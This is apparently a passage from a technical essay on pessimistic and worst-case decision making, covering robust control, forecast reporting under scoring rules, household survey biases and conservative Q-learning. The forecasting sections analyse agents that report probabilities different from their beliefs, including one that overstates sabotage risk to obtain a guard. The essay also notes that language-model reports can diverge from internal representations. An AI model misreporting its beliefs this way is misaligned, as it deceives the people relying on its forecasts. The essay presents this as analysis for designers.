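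The consumer first applies Bayes' rule to get a posterior over the two models and over the hidden growth rate in each. The consumer then distorts these probabilities, shifting weight towards the model with lower expected utility. If the posterior gives each model 50% and expected utility is $3\theta$ lower under the second, the distorted weight on the second model is about 95%. The consumer acts almost as if the second model were certain, while knowing that the evidence is evenly balanced. Hansen and Sargent call this apparent pessimism an "instrument for constructing valuations".

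In this model, the distortion in the estimated growth rate is proportional to the posterior variance, so it shrinks as the consumer learns more.

In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), the macroeconomist Christopher Sims responded to work that used worst-case methods to advise central banks. He argued that these methods are shortcuts for producing a prior. A decision maker who never writes down a prior can follow a reasonable-looking procedure without noticing that it implies beliefs they would firmly reject. Sims therefore wanted economists to work out the probabilities these methods imply, compare them with beliefs assessed directly, and discard them if they made no sense.

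He also warned that a worst-case planner that treats each choice afresh can agree to a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Something similar can happen in the one-period example. With $\theta = 2$, the agent values a contract that pays $z$ at −0.25, and it values a contract that pays $-z$ the same. If it holds both and considers them one at a time, it will pay up to 0.25 to get rid of each. It could spend 0.50 to escape two contracts whose payoffs always sum to zero.

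An agent that evaluated its whole position at once wouldn't make this mistake, because its total stake in $z$ would be zero and the distortion would vanish. Hansen and Sargent's agents solve one large problem, and a single distorted model explains all their choices within it, so those choices are consistent with each other. But a new stake in $z$ creates a new problem with a different distorted model, so the agent has to reconsider its whole position each time, which may not be practical.

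Sims also criticized the choice of errors these methods guard against. The papers he discussed let the opponent alter the coefficients of a simplified economic model. In Sims's view, the important unknowns were whether inflation affects output in the long run and whether falling prices could get out of a central bank's control. The models assumed that neither happens, so the opponent couldn't exploit either possibility. This is a problem for predictions as well as policy, because a robust planner can be very pessimistic about the quantities its opponent is allowed to change while making no allowance for error in the rest.

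Detection error probabilities partly meet Sims's demand for scrutiny, because they rule out worst-case models that would be easy to reject using the data. They don't rule out models that fit the data but look absurd for other reasons, and Sims wanted people to check for these. They also can't add a danger that the designer left out of the set of distortions.

Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, carried out the kind of check Sims had asked for. They took four models of the euro area that the European Central Bank used, found the worst-case policy across them, and worked out which priors would lead a Bayesian to choose it. These priors heavily favoured one model. If they are read as beliefs, the central bank needs a reason to favour that model so heavily. They only show which model the bank is insuring itself against if the policy is read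 as insurance, and then the loss in expected performance, which Kuester and Wieland found to be moderate, matters more.

Sims based his case on the axioms of Leonard Savage, which imply that a rational person has a single set of probabilities. He still accepted worst-case calculations as a tool for assessing uncertainty, as long as they didn't replace the assessment. Hansen and Sargent quote a 1957 letter in which Savage told the philosopher Karl Popper that he would gladly model vagueness and indecision mathematically, but despaired of finding a good way to do it. Hansen and Sargent see their work as an attempt to provide one.

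The two sides disagree more about decisions than about forecasts. Hansen and Sargent can forecast with the approximating model, and Sims would use a prior that had survived scrutiny. Neither position gives a designer a reason to report a 30.9% chance that $z$ falls below −1 merely because the agent would lose money if it did.

But the approximating model isn't necessarily a good source of forecasts either. The agent distrusts the model, and in the simplest versions of the theory the agent assigns no probabilities to the alternatives. The delivery firm's undistorted forecast of 10 therefore leaves out all of the firm's doubts, including any that the evidence supports. A Bayesian would include those doubts by giving the alternatives some weight, and the forecast might then be 10.3 or 9.6. This is probably the strongest reason to take Sims's side on forecasts, whatever such a decision maker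 would say in a survey. An agent that keeps caution out of its forecasts needs another way to include its real uncertainty in them.

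## What a worst-case decision maker says when asked for a forecast

A worst-case decision maker that uses the maximin rule to choose what forecast to give can report a different probability from the one it believes. Its report depends on how the listener rewards accuracy and on what else the decision maker has at stake.

### A penalty for squared error

Suppose someone else is relying on the courier and asks the agent for the probability of sabotage. If the agent reports $r$, it pays a penalty of $(1-r)^2$ if sabotage happens and $r^2$ if it doesn't. The agent has nothing else at stake. If the true chance of sabotage is $p$, the expected penalty is

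$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

An agent that minimises its expected penalty does best by reporting its own forecast, 7.8%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

A maximin agent instead chooses the report with the lowest worst-case expected penalty. The expected penalty can also be written as $r^2 + p(1-2r)$, which is a straight line in $p$, so the worst case is always at one end of the range of plausible probabilities. For the courier, the ends are 2% (model A) and 60% (model B).

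For reports below 50%, the worst case is 60%, and the expected penalty falls as the report rises towards 50%. For reports above 50%, the worst case is 2%, and the expected penalty rises with the report. The best report is therefore 50%.

| Report | Expected penalty if the chance is 2% | Expected penalty if the chance is 60% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| 7.8% | 0.023 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
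| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 0.356 | 0.240 | 0.356 |

The agent reports 50% because the penalty for that report is exactly 0.25 whatever the courier does. This number is neither the agent's forecast nor the prediction of either model.

If the range runs only from 2% to 30%, the worst case for any report below 50% is 30%. The expected penalty is then $r^2 + 0.3(1-2r)$, which is lowest at $r = 30\%$, where it equals 0.21. The agent therefore reports 30%, which looks like fear of sabotage. But if the range ran from 70% to 95%, it would report 70%, the lowest probability in the range. The agent always reports the plausible probability closest to 50%.

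Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent would report 2% with $\beta = 0.85$, because its plausible set then contains only model A. Raising $\beta$ to 0.95 would change the report to 50%, but the agent's posterior would be 7.8% in both cases. The report therefore fails the payoff test when the designer varies the degree of pessimism, although the posterior forecast passes.

### Why the agent reports the least predictable model

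Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove a general version of this result. They define the *entropy* of a probability distribution as the lowest expected penalty a forecaster could achieve if they knew the distribution. For squared error, the entropy of a chance $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50%. Under broad conditions, the maximin report is the best report for the plausible distribution with the highest entropy. The imaginary opponent therefore picks the distribution that is hardest to forecast, which isn't necessarily the one that does the most damage.

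For the courier, that distribution puts about 83% weight on model B, while the agent's actual weight is 10%. A logarithmic scoring rule, with a penalty of $-\log r$ if sabotage happens and $-\log(1-r)$ if it doesn't, gives the same report, because its entropy also peaks at 50%.

The principle also applies to forecasts of quantities that change over time. Giordani and Söderlind (2004), in *Solution of macromodels with Hansen–Sargent robust policies*, describe an investor who distrusts their model of dividends and forecasts them under a squared-error penalty. The investor forecasts as if shocks to dividends lasted longer than the model implies, because lasting shocks make the distant future harder to predict. Assuming that 100% of a shock carries over to the next period, instead of 99%, makes the asset's price swing about 50% more.

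Grünwald and Dawid neither recommend nor reject this way of choosing a distribution, but they warn that it can conflict with Bayes' rule. The reports of the courier agent with $\beta = 0.95$ do conflict with it. The agent reports a 50% chance of sabotage on the next job and the same chance on the job after that. If the next job ends in a cooperative delivery, its report for the following job falls to 2%. If the next job is sabotaged, the report stays at 50%. A Bayesian's current forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts it might make after the next observation, and a weighted average of 2% and 50% is below 50% unless cooperation is impossible.

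### When the agent has something else at stake

Suppose the agent itself now relies on the courier and loses $k$ if sabotage happens, on top of the scoring penalty. Its expected total loss is

$$r^2 + p(1 + k - 2r)$$

The report can't change the loss of $k$, so an agent that minimises its expected loss still reports 7.8%. But for the maximin agent, $k$ affects which model is worst.

| Effect of sabotage on the agent | Maximin report | Report that minimises expected loss |
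|---|---|---|
| Gains 1 | 2% | 7.8% |
| None | 50% | 7.8% |
| Loses 0.1 | 55% | 7.8% |
| Loses 1 | 60% | 7.8% |

The agent is hedging, because a high report reduces its penalty if sabotage happens, which is when it has already lost something. A risk-averse farmer in Mayraz's wheat-price experiment had a similar reason to skew predictions. When the loss from sabotage is 1, no report can offset it, so model B is the worst case whatever the agent reports, and the agent reports B's 60%.

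These answers of 60% and 2% match those of an agent that takes its forecasts from the worst-case model, but planning for the worst case has changed only this agent's report, not its posterior. A tester who sees only the answers can't tell the two agents apart. Tests of language models face the same difficulty because what a model reports can differ from what it represents internally. Raising the scoring penalty doesn't solve the problem. If the penalty were ten times larger, an agent that loses 1 from sabotage would report 55%, and even larger penalties would only bring the report closer to 50%.

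### Asking for a range

A maximin agent's single-number forecast gives so little information that a designer might ask for the whole range of probabilities the agent considers plausible. But no scoring rule based on whether one event happens can make reporting the true range the agent's best answer for every possible range.

Under any such rule, each answer gives the agent one payoff if sabotage happens and one if it doesn't. If the payoff after sabotage is at least as high, the answer's worst case is the low end of the agent's probability range for sabotage, and the high end doesn't affect its value. If the payoff after cooperation is higher, only the high end matters. Three possible low ends (2%, 5% and 10%) and three possible high ends (40%, 50% and 60%) make nine ranges. For each low end, at most one answer of the first type can be uniquely best, and for each high end, at most one of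 the second type can be. The nine ranges therefore have at most six uniquely best answers between them, so some agents do at least as well by misstating their range.

The designer can learn both ends of the agent's range by asking two separate questions. The first is the most the agent would pay for a contract worth 1 if the courier sabotages the job. The designer then draws a price at random between 0 and 1, and sells the agent the contract at that price if it is no higher than the agent's limit. The maximin agent does best by naming 0.02, the low end of its range for the chance of sabotage. The second question uses the same procedure for a contract worth 1 if the courier cooperates. The agent does best by naming 0.40, which implies a chance of sabotage of up to 60%.

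This works only if the agent considers each contract on its own. If it considers both together, it sets a limit of 0.50 for each, which gives it an expected gain of 0.25 whichever model is true. The truthful limits would give it only about 0.09 under model B. The designer therefore depends on the agent considering each choice separately, a habit that Sims warned could lead to a guaranteed loss.

Even a correct range leaves out the agent's weights, so a designer who wants the 7.8% still has to calculate it from the posterior.

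### When a report brings protection

An agent's forecast can also change what happens. Suppose a dispatcher sends a guard whenever the agent reports at least a 30% chance of sabotage, and the guard always prevents it. The agent's loss is 1 if sabotage occurs, plus the squared error of its forecast. If it honestly reports 7.8%, its expected loss is 0.078 from sabotage plus 0.072 from forecast error, or 0.15 in total. If it reports 30%, the guard prevents the sabotage and the agent loses only 0.09, all from forecast error.

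Even an agent that minimises its expected loss therefore overstates the danger, but a pessimistic agent would accept a larger loss to do so. If the guard added to the agent's own loss, the expected-loss agent would overstate the danger only if the guard added less than 0.06. The maximin agent would do so for any added loss up to 0.84, because its worst-case loss without a guard is at least 0.93.

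The exaggeration wouldn't show up in the outcomes, because everyone expects a guarded job to go without sabotage. Scoring only the unguarded jobs would make the problem worse, since the agent could then escape the penalty by getting a guard. A designer could instead withhold the guard at random on a few jobs and compare the results with the reports, though this would allow some sabotage.

### Household forecasts of unemployment and inflation

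Economists have used worst-case reasoning to explain real forecasts. In *Survey data and subjective beliefs in business cycle models*, Bhandari, Borovička and Ho (2019) compared a statistical model's forecasts with average answers to the University of Michigan's survey of US households, which asks what people expect to happen to the economy over the next year. From 1982 to 2015, households' forecasts were higher than the model's by an average of 1.25 percentage points for inflation and 0.58 points for unemployment. Comparing households with professional forecasters gave similar patterns. QuantEcon's *Survey Data and Subjective Beliefs in Business Cycle Models*, a lecture that replicates the work with data up to 2019, gives average gaps of 1.22 and 0.52 points.

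The size of the unemployment bias is less certain than that of the inflation bias, because survey respondents say only whether they expect unemployment to rise, fall or stay about the same. The researchers had to convert the shares of each answer into a number. The conversion assumes that households' forecasts follow a normal distribution, and it depends on how large a change people would still call "about the same".

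Both biases grow in recessions. They also tend to move together, although Bhandari and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.23. QuantEcon finds that a single factor explains about four-fifths of their joint variation, but this is limited evidence of a link because the inflation bias varies about twice as much as the unemployment bias. With the standard deviations from the 2019 paper, one factor would explain about 78% even if the two biases were unrelated. Comparisons between households provide stronger evidence. People who overestimate inflation more also tend to overestimate unemployment more, and this holds for both individuals and demographic groups.

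The inflation bias is pessimistic only if people consider inflation bad. In a Bank of England survey, between 50% and 80% of respondents said that faster price rises would weaken the British economy.

Bhandari and colleagues explain these biases with a household that fears its model of the economy is wrong. The household distorts probabilities by the exponential formula from robust control, and its degree of pessimism, $\theta$, varies over time. (Here a higher $\theta$ means more pessimism, the reverse of Hansen and Sargent's convention.) The bias in its forecast of any quantity $z$ is approximately

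$$-\theta\,\mathrm{Cov}(V, z)$$

where $V$ is the household's expected future wellbeing and the covariance measures how $V$ and $z$ move together. Unemployment is high when wellbeing is low, so the covariance is negative and the household overestimates unemployment. Because the same $\theta$ multiplies every covariance, the biases should all grow and shrink together.

The researchers chose the average and the volatility of $\theta$ to match the survey, so how well the model fits the biases is only a partial test of it. The model matches the unemployment bias almost exactly but produces an inflation bias of 0.90 points instead of 1.25. It does better on actual unemployment, where the standard deviation is 1.65 points in the data, 1.39 in the model with changing pessimism, and 0.55 in the model without it.

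### The assumption behind the survey evidence

A household in this theory could give either of two forecasts, one from the model it started with or one from the worst-case model that guides its choices. *Identifying Ambiguity Shocks in Business Cycle Models Using Survey Data* (Bhandari, Borovička and Ho, 2016), an earlier version of the work, assumes that households answer the survey from the worst-case model. The 2019 version also imposes this as a hypothesis. The research therefore assumes that caution affects stated forecasts and doesn't test whether it does.

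Bhandari and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that survey answers are biased in the way the theory describes, and that many studies link these answers to spending, borrowing and investment. These links show that people's answers are related to their choices. But a household that believed a recession was coming would also say so and spend less, without any worst-case reasoning.

The assumption also matters to the theory. QuantEcon points out that, with a standard form of utility, this household makes the same choices as one with accurate forecasts and changing risk aversion. Survey answers can distinguish the two only if the cautious household reports its distorted forecast, because both would give the same answers if it used its original model.

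Szoke (2022), in *Estimating robustness*, comes closer to a test. Szoke estimated a worst-case model from interest rates and other economic data and compared its interest-rate forecasts with those in surveys. The model reproduced the average bias in the surveys and how the forecasts changed over time. This is evidence that people report the probabilities that would justify their choices. According to QuantEcon's lecture *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?*, Szoke's explanation is that forecasters think they are being asked for forecasts that would justify their worst-case decisions. But people who were simply mistaken would also report the probabilities they act on. The same lecture describes work by Monika Piazzesi and colleagues, who explain professional interest-rate forecasts by mistaken beliefs, without worst-case reasoning.

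### Other explanations for the bias

Kamdar and Ray (2024), in *Attention-Driven Sentiment and the Business Cycle*, also find that a single component, which behaves like general optimism or pessimism, drives consumers' beliefs about the economy. In their explanation, following the economy takes effort, so consumers don't track each kind of shock separately. They gather information about whether times are good or bad overall, and associate bad times with both unemployment and inflation. Biases that move together are therefore not good evidence for worst-case reasoning in particular.

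The errors lean the same way over more than thirty years, which is harder to explain. Bhandari and colleagues argue that standard theories of learning and limited attention predict households will be correct on average. Slow learners should also be too optimistic at the start of a recession, because they haven't yet absorbed the bad news, but the survey shows more pessimism in recessions. This is a good argument against slow learning as the whole explanation, though the researchers accept that learning may play some part. It doesn't rule out a lasting false belief, such as one based on stories about past inflation.

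Forecasts could also be biased without any mistake if errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. Suppose each point by which a household underestimates inflation hurts it three times as much as each point by which it overestimates. Its best single forecast is then the number it thinks inflation has a 75% chance of staying below. If its uncertainty about inflation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.85 points, that number is 1.25 points above its average expectation, the same as the bias in the survey. Other economists have explained the much smaller biases of professional forecasters this way.

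This kind of bias should grow when people are less certain. Bhandari and colleagues found that disagreement among professional forecasters was largely unrelated to household biases. This is some evidence against the worst-case explanation, although disagreement is only a rough measure of uncertainty. The survey also doesn't penalize households for errors, so the explanation only works if they report the numbers they use for planning.

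A payoff test would compare people with opposite stakes and the same information. Someone with a large fixed-rate mortgage can gain from inflation, while someone living on a fixed pension loses from it. If people report their worst-case model, the borrower should forecast lower inflation than the pensioner, and the borrower's forecast should change with the size of the mortgage. A general mistake about the economy wouldn't produce this pattern. Choukhmane and Earnest (2026), in *Correlated Beliefs*, surveyed a representative US sample twice, six months apart, about ten areas of economic life. A survey like this could support such a test if it also recorded what people stood to gain or lose. However, borrowers and pensioners may also have experienced inflation differently. Randomly assigning the stakes, as in Mayraz's experiment, would avoid that problem.

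An agent whose forecasts are unbiased may still be reasoning from the worst case. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* (Kasa, 2012) gives an agent two imaginary companions, one that distorts its model for the worse and one that distorts it for the better. If they are equally strong, the distortions cancel and the agent acts as if it had an accurate model. Kasa acknowledges that this requires an exact balance. Still, a designer who finds no average bias in an agent's reports should also check what happens when the stakes change.

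### Which forecast a central bank should publish

A central bank that uses robust control has the same choice of forecasts as these households, and the public acts on whichever one it publishes. Giordani and Söderlind studied a simpler case, in which the bank and the public use the same accurate model but the public doesn't trust it. The public plans as if shocks to the economy lasted longer than they do. In their example, about 80% of each shock carries over to the next period, but people who fear the worst act as if the figure were up to 86%. They overreact to news, which raises the variance of inflation by 46% and that of output by 3%.

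If the bank publishes its forecasts and the public adopts them, this extra volatility disappears. Giordani and Söderlind don't ask which forecast a bank with doubts of its own should publish, but their mechanism suggests that a worst-case forecast would keep people overreacting, because it would confirm their fear that shocks last a long time.

The argument for publishing the worst case is that it explains the bank's decisions. In another example, the bank responds to a shock to costs by raising interest rates by 2.4 points if it and the public are both cautious, and by 1.9 points if neither is. People who saw only the milder forecast might wonder why rates were so high, or suspect the bank of hiding bad news. The bank can deal with this by also publishing the worst case, labelled as the scenario it is insuring against.

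The main forecast should still assume the cautious interest rates, because those are the rates the bank will set. Giordani and Söderlind do this in their approximating model, which keeps the robust policy and removes only the imaginary opponent's distortions.

Their case for publication also depends on the bank's model being right, which they call an unrealistic assumption. If the model is wrong, people who adopt its forecasts give up justified doubts. A bank with serious doubts about its model should therefore weight the alternatives by the evidence when making its main forecast, as Sims would recommend, and publish the remaining uncertainty around that forecast.

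## Pessimism in learned values: conservative Q-learning

Unlike households and central banks, agents that learn only values don't forecast particular events, such as a rise in unemployment. A designer can therefore make them pessimistic without changing any prediction about what will happen. Conservative Q-learning, a 2020 method for offline reinforcement learning, makes agents pessimistic in this way.

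### Predicting reward from a fixed record

A *Q-value* is a prediction of the total reward an agent will receive if it takes a certain action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s, a, \pi\,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current situation (the *state*), $a$ is the action, $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps later, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent learns these values by comparing each one with the reward it got plus the discounted Q-value of the action it would take next, so each estimate depends on other estimates.

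An agent that can act in the world corrects its overestimates by trying the actions and getting less reward than it predicted. An agent learning offline can't do this because it has only a fixed record of past actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* why this leads to inflated values. The record contains only the actions of whoever produced it, but the updates use the Q-values of actions that the new policy would choose. If the record lacks those actions, the agent has to extrapolate their values. Because the policy favours actions with high Q-values, it favours those whose values are mistakenly high.

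Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 40, and each estimate is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. The estimates are right on average, but at least one is almost certain to be 60, and the agent will pick an action with that estimate. It then uses the 60 to update its estimates for earlier actions, so the error spreads to them.

### How the method lowers the estimates

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, adds a penalty to the usual training objective. For a policy $\pi$ and a record $D$, training minimises

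$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

- $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]$ is the average Q-value of the actions the policy would choose in the recorded states. Minimising it pushes those values down.
- $\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]$ is the average Q-value of the actions in the record. It has a minus sign, so training pushes those values up.
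- The squared term is the ordinary learning error. It pulls each Q-value towards its target $y$, the recorded reward plus the discounted Q-value of the policy's next action.
- $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism. If it is zero, this is ordinary Q-learning.

In the version that Kumar and colleagues mostly tested, the downward push is strongest on whichever actions currently have the highest values.

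If the agent stores a separate value for every action, we can solve for the result of one update:

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\hat\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the record takes action $a$ in state $s$. An action loses value if the policy takes it more often than the record does, and gains value if the policy takes it less often.

Suppose a record of 10,000 jobs includes 1,000 in which someone relied on the courier, and the courier sabotaged 78 of those. The current policy relies on the courier half the time, and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

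| | Share of recorded jobs | Average recorded reward | Learned Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the courier | 10% | 0.922 | 0.522 |
| Go alone | 90% | 0.5 | 0.544 |
| Average for the current policy | | 0.711 | 0.533 |

The agent now slightly prefers to go alone, although relying on the courier has yielded almost twice as much reward. As its policy shifts towards going alone, the penalty on relying on the courier shrinks.

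### What the lower bound covers

The main theorem is that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's average learned value in each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. In the table, the average learned value is 0.533 and the true value is 0.711. The theorem doesn't bound each action's value separately, and the learned value of going alone is too high. Leaving out the upward push on recorded actions would give a bound for every action, but the estimates would be even lower.

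The proof assumes that every action appears at least occasionally in each recorded state, because the formula above would otherwise divide by zero. It therefore doesn't cover the missing actions that caused the original problem. The squared error doesn't pull such an action's value back up, because the record has no target for it. Choi and Xu (2026), in *RankQ*, describe CQL's pessimism about these actions as unbounded and note that their values can keep falling as offline training continues.

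Kumar and colleagues extend the theorem to some kinds of neural network, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. When the agent improves its policy while learning the values, the bound holds only if the policy also changes slowly.

"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" tests the bound on three sets of recordings of a simulated one-legged robot. It compares the reward each method predicted for its own policy with the reward that policy earned. The table gives the predicted reward minus the actual reward.

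| Source of the recordings | CQL | CQL without the upward push | Lowest of 20 ordinary estimates | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-skill and expert policies | −43.20 | −151.36 | 24,050 | 65.93 |
| A mixture of policies | −10.93 | −22.87 | 2,470 | 1,399.46 |
| One medium-skill policy | −7.48 | −156.70 | 885,000 | 4.32 |

BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Only the two versions of CQL produced estimates below the actual reward. Taking the lowest of several separately trained estimates is a common precaution, but it didn't come close to preventing overestimation. With two estimates instead of 20, the error on the medium-skill recordings was 26 trillion.

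CQL's errors are far smaller than most of the others, but its designers intended the predictions to be too low. The theorem holds whether a prediction is 7 too low or 157 too low.

### Low values as rankings and as forecasts

An agent that uses Q-values only to choose between actions doesn't need them to be accurate. If every value were 40 too low, it would make the same choices. CQL lowers some values more than others, so it can change the agent's choices. Kumar and colleagues prove that the agent maximises the reward it would expect from the recorded data, minus a penalty for departing from recorded behaviour. This caution is reasonable when untested actions might go badly.

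These Q-values are wrong as forecasts of reward, and they make even less sense as forecasts of events. In the courier example, the reward is 1 for cooperation and 0 for sabotage, so someone might read the Q-value of 0.522 as a 47.8% chance of sabotage. The record supports 7.8%. If people had used the courier in 90% of the recorded jobs instead of 10%, with the same rate of sabotage, the Q-value would be 0.966, which implies a 3.4% chance. The implied chance changes with how often people used the courier, even though the courier's behavior is the same.

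When the payoffs are reversed, the agent earns 1 from sabotage and 0 from cooperation. For the same policy, CQL then turns the average recorded reward of 0.078 into −0.322, which would imply a −32% chance of sabotage. These implied probabilities fail the payoff test, and no model of the courier could produce a negative one.

In longer tasks, a designer usually can't attempt this conversion. A low Q-value might reflect sabotage, bad weather, the agent's own later mistakes or a lack of data. Because the value doesn't identify the cause, it isn't by itself a prediction that anyone is hostile. RAMBO instead builds pessimism into the agent's predicted transitions, which are claims about what will happen.

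CQL's values don't always rank actions well, though. *A Perspective of Q-value Estimation on Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures how closely the ranking of actions by learned values matches their ranking by true values. Offline methods did much worse than methods that learn by acting. Compared with an agent trained online, CQL also usually overestimated actions that it first encountered after it began acting. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only recorded states.

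### When low values did harm

The size of the Q-values starts to matter when an agent continues learning in the real environment. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) trained a CQL agent on recordings of a robot arm picking up and placing objects, then let it practise. Its success rate dropped sharply at first, then recovered while its average Q-value, which had been far below the true rewards, rose to a realistic level.

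For example, suppose the policy in the recordings truly earns 50 and a new action truly earns 20, but CQL gives them values of 5 and −25.

| | True reward | Value after offline learning | Value after trying the new action | Same, with a floor of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded policy | 50 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| New action | 20 | −25 | 20 | 20 |

Both offline values are 45 too low, so their order is right. When the agent tries the new action, it corrects that action's value to 20 but leaves the old action's value at 5. The new action now looks better, so the agent gives up a policy that earns 50 for one that earns 20. It won't discover the mistake until it goes back to the old policy. Pessimism here makes the agent abandon a good policy it already had, whereas in the trust experiments it kept people from trying something good.

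Nakamoto and colleagues' remedy, Cal-QL, stops pushing a value down once it falls below the value of a reference policy. In the part of the objective that pushes values down, they replace $Q(s,a)$ with

$$\max\big(Q(s,a),\ V^\mu(s)\big)$$

where $V^\mu(s)$ is the expected reward of the reference policy $\mu$ from state $s$. They use the policy that produced the recordings as the reference, because they can estimate its value by adding up recorded rewards. In the example, the floor keeps the old policy's value at 50, and the new action no longer wins.

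The floor doesn't protect everything the agent has learned. If offline training had produced a policy that earns 60 but has a learned value of 50, a new action that earns 55 would still displace it, and the agent would lose 5 instead of 40.

Nakamoto and colleagues use "calibrated" more loosely than forecasters do. A calibrated weather forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time. Nakamoto and colleagues call a value calibrated as long as it is at least as high as the reference policy's true value, which still allows a large underestimate if the reference policy is poor.

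They compared the two methods on 11 tasks, with scores out of 100. CQL's average score rose from 42 before online practice to 71 afterwards, and Cal-QL's rose from 44 to 90. They also measured regret, which is how far the agent fell short of the best possible performance during practice, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Average regret was 0.41 for CQL and 0.22 for Cal-QL. The largest difference came from a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, where CQL fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99.

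Since the methods differ by only one line of code, this is good evidence that the low values caused much of the harm. But the harm was usually temporary. CQL finished below its starting score on only two of the 11 tasks.

Switching the pessimism off when practice begins doesn't solve the problem. Agents that trained with CQL and then continued with an ordinary method fell from an average of 42 to 29. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) describes a "downward spiral" that helps explain this. Suppose an action has a learned value of 5. It yields a reward of 1 and leads to a state that is worth 49 but has a learned value of 2. The agent's new target for the action is 1 + 2 = 3, so it lowers the action's value toward 3 even though the action led to a good state.

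The damage also depends on the data. In a maze task with varied recordings, CQL's values were already realistic, so the floor almost never applied and the two methods performed alike. With recordings of a single route, CQL's values were much too low, and its performance dropped and never recovered. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add that a larger $\alpha$ makes performance drop further when a CQL agent switches to ordinary online learning. Their method estimates values from longer stretches of recorded behaviour, which lets it work with a smaller $\alpha$. It avoids the drop or recovers from it quickly.

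### Better rankings and better forecasts

Some recent methods focus on ranking actions correctly. Choi and Xu object that CQL and Cal-QL both favour recorded actions over new ones, even when most of the recordings show failures. Their method, RankQ, starts from actions in successful recordings and trains the agent to rank slightly altered versions below them, heavily altered versions lower still, and random actions at the bottom. It also keeps the ordinary learning error, so rewards still influence the values.

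In simulated tests with only 200 recorded attempts per task, RankQ's average success rate was 38.2 percentage points higher than the next best method's. Its lead was much smaller on a real cube-stacking robot, where it succeeded in 64 of 72 trials and Cal-QL in 61. *RankQ* assumes that actions similar to a successful one are usually better than very different ones, which may not hold in every task. *OGPO* (2026) also prioritizes comparisons between actions, on the grounds that adding the same error to every value matters less than misjudging which action is better.

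*UNIQ* (2026) instead varies the pessimism from state to state. It measures how much several value estimates differ, calibrates that measure statistically, and penalises values more where the uncertainty is greater. This targets the pessimism better, but the resulting values are still deliberately low.

A designer who wants accurate forecasts of reward can correct the values after training. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups states with similar predicted values and compares each group's prediction with the group's average of the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next state. If the prediction is 5 but this average is 50, the method raises the prediction. It works with any value predictor, and one version never reverses the order of two predictions. An agent could therefore choose actions using pessimistic values and report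 the corrected ones.

The correction can't separate two states that had the same original value but lead to different rewards. It also can't supply evidence about actions that nobody recorded.

Correction doesn't always help, either. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to methods that predict a new policy's reward by giving some recorded steps more weight than others. The correction reduced the error in 11 of 12 combinations of robot recordings and policies. But for the prediction method that had been the most accurate of the four tested, it raised the average error on these recordings from 0.465 to 1.03.

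### Averaging over world models instead

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) questions whether offline learning needs added pessimism. Its agent, NEUBAY, learns world models and maximizes expected payoff averaged over a posterior on those models, instead of planning for the worst one. Calculating an exact posterior would be impractical, so NEUBAY approximates it with 100 separately trained neural networks, weighted equally.

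A small example shows how this differs from a penalty. An agent can choose between two arms 100 times. The record contains only the first arm, which gives a reward half the time. The networks disagree little about the first arm and about ten times as much about the second. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chooses the first arm. NEUBAY tries the second arm briefly and then settles on whichever looks better. The trial loses a little reward if the second arm is worse and gains a lot if it is much better. NEUBAY would give the courier a trial for the same reason, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent assigns no value to one.

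Removing the penalty brings back the original problem of inflated values. NEUBAY deals with this by simulating long sequences, often 64 to 512 steps. It adds up the rewards that a model predicts along the way and uses a learned Q-value only for what comes after the last step. Errors in that Q-value matter much less after a long sequence because it is discounted more. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is weighted at 90% after 10 steps but only about 8% after 256.

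Long sequences can also drift from reality, so NEUBAY stops when its networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. When Ni and colleagues made it stop much sooner, its average score on 12 sets of robot recordings fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and its Q-values were far higher than its actual performance justified. So an agent without added pessimism can still forecast reward very poorly.

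On those 12 sets, the best pessimistic method scored 83.6, so NEUBAY was competitive but not the best overall. It did relatively well when the recordings were of poor quality or reasonably varied. When they covered a narrow range of behaviour, it was among the best methods in only 3 of 15 cases.

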